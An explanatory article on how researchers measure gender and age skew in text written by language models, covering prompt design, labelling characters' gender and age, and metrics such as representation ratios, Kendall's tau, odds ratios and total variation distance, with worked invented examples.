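# Gender and age skew in text written by language models: where it concentrates and how it is measured

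## What gender and age skew in generated text means

Gender and age skew in generated text is the tendency of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, to write about one gender or age group more than some standard of comparison would predict. It is easiest to see when a request doesn't mention people. *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (Sojib, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Write a story about saving money." This request specifies only the subject, so the model has to invent a main character, that character's age and daily life, a problem, and someone who solves it.

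Skew shows up only across many stories, since the protagonist of any one story has to be someone. Older people save money as well as young ones, but when Sojib and colleagues asked three models to write about "future savings" for "a person", the median age of the protagonists was 26. That figure comes from nine stories, but across all 22 everyday subjects in the study, from rising prices to making friends, the median was still only 30. None of the requests mentioned youth.

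### Basic terms

Skew means that the gender or age mix in generated text differs from a stated baseline. The researcher chooses the baseline, which can be a population statistic, text by human writers, people's beliefs, or an equal split. This choice affects how large the skew appears. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) compared the same stories about 106 occupations with both US labour statistics and people's ratings of how male or female each job seemed to them. In stories by Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, the share of men was on average about 20 percentage points below the labour statistics and about 25 below the ratings.

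So "no skew" has no single meaning. If nine in ten workers in an occupation are women, and a model makes nine in ten of the workers it describes women, its text has no skew relative to labour statistics but a large skew relative to an equal split. Calling a difference "skew" leaves open whether it is unfair, while the more common term "bias" tends to conflate the difference with unfairness. Ghosh and Wilson (2025), in *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems and found that 155 gave no working definition of bias.

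A topic domain is a subject or kind of content shared by a group of texts, such as an occupation, personal finance, animal stories or family life. An open prompt names a subject but no gender or age, so the model has to supply them. Matched prompts are identical except for the gender or age they mention. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) used both kinds of prompt in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*. Their open prompts gave a worker's occupation and education but not gender, and their matched prompts added the gender.

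Open prompts leave gender and age unspecified, so they show whom a model writes about by default. Matched prompts specify the gender or age, so they show what else in the text changes with it, but not whom the model would have written about otherwise. Sojib and colleagues point out that an evaluator who asks only for stories about older adults won't notice how rarely models write about them unasked.

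Representation is who appears in the text and how often, while portrayal is what those people do and say and how the text describes them. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) shows that one can improve without the other. The researchers asked three models for biographies and personas (written profiles of invented people) in 63 occupations, without mentioning gender. Women appeared more often than they do in the US workforce, even in many jobs that men dominate. But the wording differed by gender, which a count of characters would not detect. Words such as "empathy", "passion" and "yoga" were more common in the texts about women, and "sports" and "basketball" in the texts about men.

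A language model first learns to predict the next word in very large text collections. Post-training then uses example answers and feedback on the model's replies to turn it into an assistant. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) gives a small example. Before the feedback stage, a version of GPT-4o-mini answered "What is 44:4" with a ratio of adults to infants for a user named Melissa, and with chromosomes and genetic algorithms for a user named Anthony. After that stage, both users got 11. The researchers add that one or two replies can't support conclusions, but the example gives an idea of how much post-training can change.

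Synthetic data is text that developers generate with a model and then use to train or test models. A developer who generates a hundred thousand stories this way also gets the mix of genders and ages among the stories' characters, even if no one has checked it.

### Three questions about people and topics

Researchers use the terms "gender bias" and "age bias" for three different things, and readers easily mistake findings about one for findings about another.

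One kind of skew is in which people appear in text about a given topic. Chen and colleagues asked ten models for the opening of a story whose main character had a particular occupation, along with that character's full name. They repeated the request 75 times for each occupation and model, always in a fresh conversation, and inferred the characters' genders from their names. The result for a topic is a share, such as the percentage of fictional lawyers who are women. The young savers in the opening example illustrate the same kind of skew in age.

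Skew can appear in which topics a model writes about when the prompt specifies a person's gender or age. *Bias Out-of-the-Box* (2021) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, made men plumbers, truck drivers and software engineers, and made women babysitters, maids and social workers. Of the more common jobs, only writer, reporter and sales representative were split roughly evenly. For age, *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (Wang, Brignac and colleagues, 2025) asked four models to fill in profiles of people from different generations. When the prompt described a Baby Boomer, Llama 3.1 70B made the person a political conservative every time, although the models otherwise wrote mostly liberals.

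Over 90% of the software engineers in the GPT-2 study were men. GPT-2 might also make a software engineer a man if asked for one, but the study did not test this. The figure also doesn't mean that most of the men were software engineers, since a job can be almost entirely male and still be a small part of what a model writes about men.

Wang and colleagues also distinguish between associating a trait with a group and departing from the real population. When the prompt stated the gender, three of their four models made both men and women liberal at least 98% of the time. Comparing matched prompts would show almost no difference between the genders in these models, but comparing the output with a population baseline would show that it is far from any actual electorate.

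Skew can also appear in how text changes with the person it is addressed to, and the text need not contain a character. Eloundou and colleagues give the example of a request for 5 simple projects for "ECE", which can stand for early childhood education or for electrical and computer engineering. When they changed only the user's name, the balance between the two readings shifted. If a woman gets education projects where a man gets engineering projects, the replies follow a familiar stereotype. When the researchers replaced "5" with "some" in the request, the replies followed the same distribution for both names, which is a good reason to distrust any conclusion from a single wording.

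Even careful studies can leave it unclear whether a prompt describes a story's character or its reader. Sojib and colleagues asked for a story "for an older adult", and they acknowledge that a model could take this phrase as a description of the audience. A gentle story about a granddaughter explaining a phone might then reflect a guess about what an older reader would like rather than what older people are like.

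Separating the questions also resolves some apparent contradictions. Eloundou and colleagues found that post-training with feedback greatly reduced stereotyped differences in how users were treated. Gadhia and colleagues found that each stage of post-training made OLMo 3, an openly published model, more likely to write a worker of unspecified gender as a woman. The two teams studied different models, so neither result directly tests the other. Both could still be true of a single model, because it can treat users with different names alike whatever mix of characters it writes into stories.

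### Why an even total can hide a strong skew

Suppose half the stories in a collection are about nurses, all of them women, and half are about firefighters, all of them men. The opposite skews cancel out, so the collection as a whole is evenly split by gender even though each subject features only one.

Real models have come close to this. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) covers four models from different companies. Men made up between 0% and 5% of the characters who were nurses, receptionists, interior designers and cashiers. For butchers, farmers, cab drivers, firefighters and construction workers, the figure was between 95% and 100% in most cases. A tester who pooled equal numbers of stories from the two groups would find roughly as many men as women and might well conclude that the model was balanced. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reports a milder case. Across 41 occupations, women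 were on average only modestly over-represented compared with US labour statistics, but individual occupations varied widely, and men were most over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians.

Another weakness of the total is that it depends on the choice of topics as well as on the model. Adding more firefighter stories to the imaginary collection would make it mostly male, even though the model had not changed.

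Age averages can mislead in a similar way. If half the stories are about first jobs and have heroes aged 22, and half are about retirement and have heroes aged 72, the heroes' average age is 47 even though none of them is 47. Such a gap is plausible, since Sojib and colleagues found that only 6% of the protagonists in their open-prompt stories were between 40 and 59.

### Early tests

The best-known early figure comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3. The researchers gave the model fragments such as "The detective was a" and compared the probability that a male word would come next ("man", "male") with the probability of a female one. Of 388 occupations, 83% leaned male, including jobs that need a long education, such as legislator, banker and professor emeritus, and jobs that need physical strength,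 such as mason and millwright. Midwives, nurses, receptionists and housekeepers leaned female. When the researchers added "competent", as in "The competent detective was a", most occupations leaned further towards men, while "incompetent" left the average lean about the same. The 83% is a count of occupations and does not measure how far each one leaned. It also concerns only one next word, while later studies look at whole stories. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a similar test on another model, in which 78% of 323 occupations leaned male. The two tests used different occupations and sentence templates, so the five-point gap means little.

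A year after the GPT-3 test, Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021) published *BOLD*, by their account the largest set of prompts at that time for measuring social bias in open-ended English text. It had 23,679 prompts, while a closely related earlier study had used 60. The team, mostly at Amazon, took sentences from English Wikipedia, cut each one off after six to nine words ("A flight nurse is a registered") and had models finish it. The original endings served as the human baseline. Only 6.57% of the texts about professions had a detectable gender. Among those, men outnumbered women in most fields, and women outnumbered men in healthcare. Averaged over the professions, Wikipedia had 2.29 male texts for each female one, compared with 3.18 for GPT-2 and 1.25 for Google's BERT. A model could therefore match the human baseline and still write about far more men than women. Later models behave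 differently, and many now write about women more often than men in stories about work, so the 83% figure should be applied only to GPT-3.

### Limits of the evidence

Researchers have studied age far less than gender. In the review by Ghosh and Wilson, 151 of the 189 papers dealt with gender and 39 with age. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 bias tests for medium-sized models; 26 cover gender, and only two are listed as covering age. BOLD has no prompts about age. The study by Sojib and colleagues is one of the few that look at age in complete stories, but it used only three models and one English prompt template.

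Most studies of either kind use English, and much of the work on occupations takes American labour statistics as its baseline. Ghosh and Wilson object that this means viewing the world through a Western lens. The tests can also be hard to apply in other languages. Finnish, for instance, uses the same third-person singular pronoun, *hän*, for everyone, so a test that swaps "he" for "she" can't be used in Finnish.

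Most studies also recognise only two genders. *ProText* (2026) criticises the field in general for this, and *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) found that about 68% of the multilingual studies it surveyed represent only men and women, while about 17% consider non-binary people. The reasons are often practical. Gadhia and colleagues kept to two genders because the US labour statistics report only two. Brown and colleagues counted only male and female pronouns in their study of descriptive words because it is hard to tell automatically when "they" refers to one person.

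Mickel and colleagues looked for non-binary people in model-generated biographies and personas. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 produced none in any occupation, and GPT-4o-mini produced none in 35 of the 63 occupations, although about 1.6% of the US population is non-binary. That left too few texts to analyse how the models portray non-binary people.

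## Eliciting text and identifying gender and age in it

To measure skew, researchers choose topics, write prompts about them, have a model answer each prompt many times, find the main character in every answer, and record that character's gender or age. These steps come before any statistical analysis, and a poor choice at any of them can change the result.

### Choosing topics and writing prompts

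The choice of topics often depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues used two baselines, US labour statistics and people's ratings, so they could include only occupations that appeared in both. The labour statistics treat writers and authors as one category while the ratings separate them, so the team compared both jobs with the same official figure. In *Neutrality Bites*, a study of stories about talking animals, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) took seven animals from a survey of 300 popular children's books. They also varied the setting, since people may associate a kitchen with women and a farm with men.

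The choice of topics can skew a result. Gadhia and colleagues narrowed 84 occupations down to 15, partly on the basis of a trial run. One group of the 15 consisted of jobs that men dominate in reality but that the model mostly assigned to women. The researchers acknowledge that this selection may overstate the model's skew toward women, although nearly all 84 occupations skewed the same way in the trial.

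An open prompt has to name a subject without hinting at a gender or age. Finkley and colleagues did this by quoting a bear in the first person: "and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.' Upon arriving". The model then has to refer to the bear somehow as it continues the story. About 1,300 readers of *The Pudding*, a data journalism site, had completed the same line in an earlier survey. The survey was described to them as being about "our predictive tendencies" to keep them from thinking about gender.

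Changing a few words turns an open prompt into a set of matched ones. Sojib and colleagues used the request "Generate a 500 word story about online banking for a person", and replaced "a person" with "a younger adult" or "an older adult". Gadhia and colleagues had 30 open prompts and 60 matched ones. They collected twice as many answers to each open prompt as to each matched one, so that each design produced 9,600 narratives.

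The matched prompts in Wan and Chang (2024), *White Men Lead, Black Women Help?*, specify much more about the person. Their Language Agency Bias Evaluation (LABE) includes requests such as "Generate a personal biography for Keisha, a 40 year old Black female chef." Forty names, twelve occupations and five ages give 2,400 biography prompts, and another 3,000 prompts request reference letters and reviews of professors. Prompts for a man and a woman can't match in every other detail if they include gender-typical names, because names carry other associations too. Using five names for each combination of race and gender makes it less likely that one unusual name distorts the result. The prompts state ages from 20 to 60, but the LABE scores compare only genders and races, so the ages just add variety.

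Real chat logs are a third source of text. They show which topics people ask about and how they word their requests, which invented prompts can only approximate. If many users ask for stories without describing a character, the logs also show what characters the model writes in ordinary use.

Open prompts show who appears in the text, and matched prompts show what else changes with gender or age. Matched prompts can also show how replies depend on the user, if the changed detail describes the user rather than a character. Chat logs record how a model replies to its users, but differences in the replies may reflect differences in the requests, since women and men may ask for different things, as may younger and older people. For example, women might get more replies about teaching because more of them are teachers. Researchers can avoid this problem by resending a logged request with only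 the user's name changed, which turns it into a matched prompt.

### Generating the texts

The number of repetitions limits what a study can show. With the 75 stories that Chen and colleagues collected for each occupation and model, a share of women near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Finkley and colleagues repeated every combination of animal, setting and temperature 50 times. Sojib and colleagues collected only three stories per prompt and model, enough to look for a pattern across many subjects but too few to show much about any one of them. Each story also needs a new conversation, because a model with its earlier stories in context may repeat or avoid their characters.

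Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Finkley and colleagues found little difference in skew between temperatures, while Gadhia and colleagues found that higher temperatures made female workers less common.

Other settings can matter far more. Most chatbots write from left to right, but a diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in an order that depends on its settings. Che, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Unmasked?*, studied LLaDA, an openly available diffusion model. At each step, its default rule draws a candidate word for every blank and keeps the candidates with the highest probability. A blank that draws the less likely pronoun tends to stay blank and get another draw, so the likelier pronoun is chosen more often than its probability warrants. The rule also fills in the words the model is most certain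 of before it reaches the first pronoun, and this early text tends to make "he" more likely.

In stories about managers, LLaDA initially assigned a 66% probability to the manager being a woman, but only 21% of the managers in the finished stories were women. Someone who tested LLaDA with its default settings would probably attribute this skew toward men to the model, although it came from the default sampling method. Che and colleagues read the 66% directly from the model's probabilities for the blanks, which takes one pass through the model, while estimating such a figure from 120 sampled stories takes 11,520 passes. Across occupations, the two kinds of estimate agreed closely as long as the sampling method did not distort the model's probabilities.

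### Labelling gender

This invented passage contains several of the problems that a labelling method has to deal with:

> Casey had been at the bank for six weeks and still got lost on the way to the canteen. On Friday Mr Okafor came by with the loan files. He said he had made worse mistakes in his first year, and that nobody expected Casey to know everything yet. Casey was too old to enjoy hearing this, but thanked him and went back to work.

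The simplest method is to count pronouns. The passage has four masculine pronouns and no feminine ones, so this method classifies Casey as a man. But all four refer to Mr Okafor, and the passage never gives Casey's gender.

Counting pronouns misidentifies a protagonist's gender often enough to matter. Che and colleagues had people label the protagonist's gender in 200 stories and compared two automatic methods against those labels. Pronoun counts were right for 91.0% of the stories, and a language model that read each story was right for 98.5%. The team then checked 100 stories on which the two methods disagreed. The language model was right on 72 of these and the pronoun count on 23. Most of the pronoun count's errors came from other characters' pronouns.

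The choice of method for identifying gender also affected one of the study's conclusions. The team measured how steeply the share of women in the stories rose with the model's own probability of a woman, both under LLaDA's default rule and under a version that ignores which word a blank has drawn. The slope was steeper under the default rule, meaning that it exaggerated the model's leanings more. The slopes differed by 0.28 with the language model's labels but by only 0.15 with pronoun counts, which was too small to rule out chance.

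#### Linking pronouns to the character

Coreference software works out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. It should link "he" and "his" to Mr Okafor and find no pronoun for Casey. Finkley and colleagues needed such software because the pronouns in their stories about bears and pigs could also refer to other characters, often farmers, or to objects such as a jar of honey. They sorted the stories by whether the text referred to the animal with feminine, masculine, neutral or no pronouns. They checked 200 labels by hand and found a mean F1 score of 0.95.

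F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of stories given a label that deserve it, and recall is the share of stories deserving a label that receive it. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The software found every female animal in the sample (recall 1.00), but one in five of its feminine labels for animals was wrong (precision 0.80), so F1 was 0.89. This error rate isn't visible in the mean because the other three labels scored higher.

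Unreliable labels distort results most when the group is small. The software labelled 513 of the study's 23,800 animals feminine, or 2.2%. If a fifth of those labels are wrong, the true figure is nearer 1.7%. The researchers report rechecking by hand only the stories with neutral pronouns or none. Correcting the likely error would strengthen their conclusion that female animals are rare, though the precision estimate is rough because it comes from about 50 stories.

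#### Using names

Chen and colleagues did not identify gender from pronouns because stories often have several characters and some are in the first person. Instead, they took the full names that their prompt had requested and used a program that estimates how likely a name is to belong to a man or a woman. When they checked 3,000 stories by hand, the labels were 98.77% accurate.

Names solve the problem of Mr Okafor, but *ProText* lists some names as gender-neutral, including Casey, Alex, Charlie and Jordan. Chen and colleagues excluded a name only if its score fell between 0.49 and 0.51, where 0.5 is an even split. If 55% of the Caseys in the program's records were women, the program would label every Casey a woman. This matters little when models mostly use names like Emily and Daniel. It would matter much more for a model that used neutral names to leave gender unspecified, because the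 program would assign a gender anyway. A scale from male to female also can't identify a non-binary character, whatever the name.

#### Asking a language model

Methods that identify gender from pronouns work poorly on first-person stories, because the narrator is "I" throughout. Gadhia and colleagues found that 15.9% of the narratives they had requested about a man or a woman were in the first person and had no gendered pronouns. They therefore had another language model label each narrative "male", "female" or "none", using clues such as names and titles.

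The researchers checked this method on their matched prompts, which specified the gender. The label agreed with the prompt in 90.5% of cases, was "none" in 4.0%, and was the opposite gender in 5.5%. Some disagreements may not be labelling errors, because the model that wrote the story may have ignored the prompt. Stories written to a stated gender may also contain more clues than stories where the model had to choose, which would make them easier to label. So the 90.5% doesn't directly give the accuracy for the open prompts, where the researchers needed the labels.

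A language model used as a labeller can also add stereotypes of its own. *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models* (2025) used one to label narrators and checked 200 texts by hand. Accuracy was at least 92.5%, but some of the errors reflected stereotypes. The model labelled one narrator of unclear gender male for ironing a suit, and another female for getting a manicure. A study of stereotypes that used these labels would partly measure the labeller's stereotypes. It would count a story about a gender-neutral narrator getting a manicure as evidence that the model that wrote it associates manicures with women.

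Non-binary characters can also be missed at this stage. When Che and colleagues checked 200 stories, all three of the language model's errors were non-binary protagonists whose gender it marked as unclear. These errors barely affect the balance of men and women, but they remove non-binary people from the count. *ProText* reports that its automatic judge did especially badly on texts that give no gender, because they often had a second character with pronouns, as Casey's story does.

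### Word lists and trained classifiers

Word lists can extend a gender count beyond pronouns to words such as "wife" and "brother". But they ignore context, so "he never had a brother" still counts as a mention of a brother. In Casey's story, a list of words for youth would match "young" and miss "no longer".

The problem gets worse when researchers measure how a text describes someone. Psychologists distinguish agency, which covers assertion and achievement, from communion, which covers warmth and care for others. Many earlier studies measured the two by counting words from agentic and communal lists. But a sentence can show someone taking charge without using any listed word, and "she was not a confident leader" might well be counted as agentic because it contains "confident" and "leader".

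Wan and Chang tested a published pair of word lists on 373 sentences, each either agentic or communal. The lists classified 46.65% of the sentences correctly, which is worse than chance. Calling every sentence communal would give exactly the same score, since 174 of the 373 were communal, and the published F1 scores also fit this explanation. The lists were therefore useless on these sentences, but the test doesn't show how well they would work on text with many of the listed words.

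Because of this poor result, Wan and Chang trained a classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples. They took sentences from Wikipedia biographies and had GPT-3.5 rewrite each one in an agentic and a communal version. Two native English speakers then labelled the new sentences, free to disagree with the intended label, and the team removed ambiguous ones. They used about 80% of the remaining 3,724 sentences to train Google's BERT. The classifier was right on 91.69% of the 373 test sentences. An earlier classifier, built for reference letters, was right 66.49% of the time.

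The test was easier than real use, though. GPT-3.5 generated the test sentences in the same way as the training sentences, and they were meant to be clearly agentic or clearly communal. Ordinary biographies contain many sentences that are neither, such as "He moved to Ohio in 1990", but the classifier has to give them one of those two labels.

### Estimating age

English pronouns don't change with age, and a name only loosely indicates when someone was born, so unless the text states an age, a labeller has to infer it from the character's life. Casey's six weeks in the job and kindly senior colleague suggest an age of about 23. But Casey is also "no longer young enough" to enjoy the reassurance, so could be 45 and starting a second career. The passage supports the label "adult" but not a specific age.

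Most of the stories that Sojib and colleagues collected with open prompts are like this. Only 24% stated an age or even a decade, compared with 66% of the stories for younger adults and 74% for older adults. The researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, label each story without telling it which model had written the story or which age the prompt had named. It had to quote up to three clues, such as career stage, grandchildren or retirement, then give an age in years and rate its confidence. The instructions did not allow it to leave the age blank, so it would have had to give a number even for Casey.

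This makes the labeller's stereotypes hard to separate from the findings. If the labeller assumes that new employees are in their twenties, a story about a 50-year-old beginner is counted as evidence that models write about the young. Middle-aged characters may be mislabelled most often, because middle age has fewer obvious markers like a first job or retirement. Part of their shortage in the study could come from the labelling. The researchers did not have people label the ages independently, and they list this as future work.

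They checked the age labels in two other ways. The median age in the open-prompt stories was 30 whether they used all the labels, only high-confidence labels, or only stories that stated an age. They also compared the stories without using age labels. Software converted each story into a list of numbers representing its content, and the open-prompt stories were on the whole closer to those for younger adults than to those for older adults. Similarity of content is not the same as age, but this agreement would be surprising if the age labels were badly wrong.

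#### When formal writing looks older

A test of a related task shows how wrong a model's guess about age can be. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models, most of them at or near the frontier in mid-2026, three handwritten answers to an exam question about happiness and asked them to match each answer to one of the three writers. A boy of 17 had written formally about happiness as a concept with many interpretations. A woman of 28 had written about feeling at home, and a man of 45 about hockey tickets.

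DeepSeek V4 wrongly attributed the boy's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 attempts, and GPT-4o and Grok 4.5 did so in 34 of 42. Claude Fable 5 did so in only 3 of 36. The three weakest models were about as accurate overall as random guessing, but reported an average confidence between 73% and 88%. For five of the six models, confidence was either unrelated to being right or higher when the model was wrong.

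The models did much worse when they had to estimate the boy's age without a list of options. Lee accepted any estimate within three years, or any range that included 17, but the three weakest models never gave one. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 33%, and Claude Fable 5 reached 26%. Context in the prompt also affected how often models matched all three answers. Mentioning that the answers came from a community-college biology exam lowered Claude Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%, while a reminder that writers adapt to their audience raised GPT-5.6 Sol's from 63% to 84%.

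Lee deliberately chose texts whose style contradicted the writer's age and used only three answers to one question, so the results show that the error can be severe but not how often it occurs. The study also had no human guessers, and the same answers might have fooled people too.

None of these error rates apply directly to characters in stories. Lee's models had to guess who had written a text, mostly from its style. In a story, details such as a pension or a school run can indicate a character's age. A narrator's formal style doesn't, though style matters more when the character is also the narrator or the story is mostly dialogue. Claude Opus 5.5, which labelled the ages for Sojib and colleagues, was also not one of the six models tested.

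Sojib and colleagues asked for an age without offering options, which was the harder format in Lee's test, and used the labeller's confidence as a check. Lee's results are a reason to be careful with both, and suggest giving the confidence check less weight than the stories that state an age. But only about 48 of the 198 open-prompt stories state one, and they may not be typical of the rest. A better test would let the labeller answer "unknown" and have people label a sample of the other 150.

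## Measuring how skew differs between topics

Once every text has a label, researchers can calculate the skew in each topic and compare topics. They use several measures, which can give different results for how large the skew is and which topic is most skewed.

### Shares and ratios

The simplest measure is the group share:

share of women = texts about women / all labelled texts

Its weakness is that the result depends on which texts count as labelled. Suppose 100 stories have 30 women, 20 men and 50 characters of unstated gender. Women are 30% of all the characters but 60% of those with a known gender. When Finkley and colleagues had models continue a story about a talking cat, 88.6% of the cats had neutral pronouns or none. A female share among the gendered cats would therefore describe only about one story in nine.

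A share also gives no hint of whether it is high or low for its topic. The representation ratio adds this by dividing by the baseline:

representation ratio = share in the text / share in the baseline

*Laissez-Faire Harms* (Shieh, Vassel and colleagues, 2024) divided each gender's share of the people in model-written stories by its share in the US census, so a ratio of 1 means that the two match. The stories were written by five models and covered school, work and personal relationships. The median ratio was 1.07 for women and 0.10 for non-binary people, who appeared about a tenth as often in the stories as in the census.

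The ratio is awkward for comparing topics because its highest possible value depends on the baseline. If women hold 5% of the jobs in an occupation and make up 10% of the characters a model writes in that occupation, the ratio is 2, although the characters are still mostly men. If women hold 60% of the jobs, the ratio can't exceed 1.67 even when every character is a woman. A list of topics sorted by this ratio will tend to have male-dominated occupations at the top.

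### An invented example with four topics

In a made-up example, a model writes equally many stories about car repair, investing, school life and childcare, and women are the main characters in 20%, 30%, 70% and 80% of them, respectively. Overall, half the main characters are women.

The average signed deviation measures how far the topics lie from a baseline, and in which direction:

average signed deviation = sum of (share in the text − baseline share) / number of topics

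The four topics deviate from an equal split by −30, −20, +20 and +30 points, so the signed average is zero. The average absolute deviation, which ignores the minus signs, is 25 points. An evaluator who published only the signed average would report no skew for a model that is at least 20 points off in every topic.

The signed average is still useful for detecting a general lean. Chen and colleagues applied it to the share of men in 106 occupations, and all ten of their models averaged below the US labour statistics, by 14 points (Gemma 2 2B) to 29 points (Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B). But the measure always equals the model's average share minus the baseline's average share, so it can't show which occupations are off. For example, in their results, replacing the labour statistics with people's ratings of how male each job seems lowers every model's score by the same 5.4 points.

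If women's share of the characters rises by 15 points in each invented topic, to 35%, 45%, 85% and 95%, the overall share rises to 65% and the average signed deviation to +15 points. The average absolute deviation is still 25 points, because car repair and investing move towards an equal split by as much as school life and childcare move away from it. But school life and childcare now account for 80 of the 100 points of total absolute deviation, up from 50. This fraction is a simple measure of how concentrated the skew is, though it depends on how finely the researcher divides the topics and how many stories each one gets.

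The order of the topics hasn't changed at all. Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings are by comparing every possible pair of topics:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Without ties, a Kendall's tau of 0.7 means that 85% of topic pairs are in the same order in both rankings. Tau does not measure the general level of skew. Adding 15 points to each of four topics reverses none of their six pairs, so tau between the old and new rankings is 1. Tau also counts a reversal between topics at 50% and 51% as heavily as one between topics at 20% and 80%.

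The study by Chen and colleagues similarly found a large difference in level but substantial agreement in ranking. Its models wrote about far fewer men than either baseline would predict, yet tau between the models' rankings and people's ratings was between 0.46 and 0.74. Tau with the labour statistics was lower for all ten models, between 0.34 and 0.66, though the difference was tiny for GPT-4o (0.57 against 0.54). *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (Kotek, Dockum and Sun, 2023) had already found that models followed people's beliefs about jobs more closely than labour statistics, using ambiguous sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two workers.

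The odds ratio is another way to compare two shares. The odds of a share are the share divided by the remainder, so a share of 80% has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

odds ratio = odds in one set of texts / odds in the other

In the invented example, every topic moved by the same number of points, but the other two measures give different answers about which one changed most:

| Topic | Women before | Women after | Ratio of shares | Odds ratio |
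|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car repair | 20% | 35% | 1.75 | 2.2 |
| Investing | 30% | 45% | 1.50 | 1.9 |
| School life | 70% | 85% | 1.21 | 2.4 |
| Childcare | 80% | 95% | 1.19 | 4.8 |

Car repair has the largest ratio of shares because it started with the smallest share of women. Childcare has the largest odds ratio because its share of men fell from one in five to one in twenty. Odds ratios treat the two genders symmetrically, so swapping men and women turns 4.8 into 1/4.8. But they are easy to misread, because an odds ratio of 4.8 doesn't mean nearly five times as many women.

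### Comparing words and age groups

For portrayal, researchers often compare how frequently certain words occur. They divide by the length of the text, since longer stories contain more of every kind of word:

log-rate ratio = ln(rate per 1,000 words in one set / rate per 1,000 words in the other)

Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Bias*, used the log-rate ratio to compare bedtime stories that 16 models wrote for a daughter or a son. Agentic words occurred 34.88 times per 1,000 words in stories for sons and 32.14 times in stories for daughters. The log-rate ratio is 0.082, so these words were about 8.5% more frequent for sons. The logarithm gives doubling and halving the same size (+0.69 and −0.69). It also lets researchers subtract one log-rate ratio from another, as this team did to get a single score for alignment with stereotypes.

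The measure's accuracy depends on how well the word list matches readers' impressions. Three people compared 50 pairs of these stories. Their judgements of warmth matched the counts of communal words fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.67. Their judgements of agency had a correlation of only 0.25 with the counts of agentic words, too weak to rule out chance. An 8.5% difference in agentic words may therefore not mean that readers would find the characters differently assertive.

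Age usually has more than two groups, so a single share can't describe it. Total variation distance covers all the groups at once:

total variation distance = ½ × sum over all groups of |share in the text − share in the baseline|

Suppose the baseline is 40% young, 35% middle-aged and 25% old, while the text has 60%, 15% and 25%. The gaps are 20, 20 and 0 points, so the distance is half their sum, or 20 points. One in five characters would need to be in a different age group for the text to match the baseline. Song and Hong (2026) explain in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* that the distance is also the largest gap in the share of any group or combination of groups.

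The distance doesn't show which groups are overrepresented or underrepresented, and it can be small even when one group has a large gap, so Song and Hong also report the biggest single gap. Both measures can still be small when the text leaves out a small group entirely. If 2% of a population is over 85 and the text has nobody that old, both may be only 2 points, but the representation ratio for that group would be 0, which makes the omission obvious.

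### Choosing a baseline

Most of these measures need a baseline, and changing it can remove a skew or reverse its direction. In another invented example, a model makes 40% of its financial advisers women:

| Baseline | Women in the baseline | Deviation of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Workforce | 32% | +8 points |
| Adult population | 51% | −11 points |
| Novels by human writers | 25% | +15 points |
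| People's beliefs about the job | 40% | 0 points |
| Equal split | 50% | −10 points |

Workforce statistics suit text that is meant to describe real work, but they differ between countries. *Measuring Normative and Descriptive Biases in Language Models Using Census Data* (Touileb, Øvrelid and Velldal, 2023) therefore scores ten models against official figures from France, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States. Workforce statistics also don't cover unpaid activities such as saving money or making friends, for which the whole population is a more natural baseline. The result then depends on which population count is used. For one set of Korean personas, Song and Hong got a distance of 1.81 points from the 2026 population register but 0.56 from the 2024 census of Korean nationals.

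There are no population figures for talking cats, so the baseline has to be text by human writers. In the reader survey that Finkley and colleagues used, 52.7% of the cats people wrote about had neutral pronouns or none, far below the models' 88.6%. A human baseline reflects its writers' habits, which may themselves be skewed.

Beliefs are the right comparison for testing whether a model follows stereotypes. Chen and colleagues used ratings from 2003 on a scale of 1 to 7 and converted them to percentages, so the midpoint of 4 became 50% men. But someone who rates a job 4 may not think that half its workers are men. The deviations from this baseline are therefore less reliable than the tau values, which depend only on the order of the jobs.

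Using an equal split of men and women as the reference requires no data and makes topics easy to compare, but it counts any realistic description of midwives as heavily skewed. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) measures the same model outputs against both the US workforce and an equal split, treating each as a reference that could be considered fair.

### Matching the world or an ideal

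Researchers disagree about whether a model ought to match the world. Chen and colleagues worry that writing about too many women misrepresents the workforce and could create a new stereotype that women dominate certain jobs. Wang and colleagues object to judging models only against real data, because a model that perfectly reproduced an unequal society would pass while helping to preserve the inequality. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) say in *Bias in Language Models* that this matters because bedtime stories may influence which occupations children believe are open to them.

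Much of the disagreement about which distribution a model should match is about what the text is for. A simulated survey of nurses needs roughly the real mix of nurses, because an idealised mix would give wrong answers, but a bedtime story doesn't need to match the labour market. Anyone who rejects the real distribution still has to choose an ideal. It could be an equal split within every occupation, or an equal split overall with some variation between occupations, and a model could meet the second standard while falling far short of the first.

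Muthukumarana and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing matched prompts with each other. Their principle is that when a child's interests are unknown, changing only the child's gender shouldn't systematically narrow the activities and roles in the story. The comparison needs no outside statistics, but a model that wrote only about male astronauts for every child would satisfy the principle.

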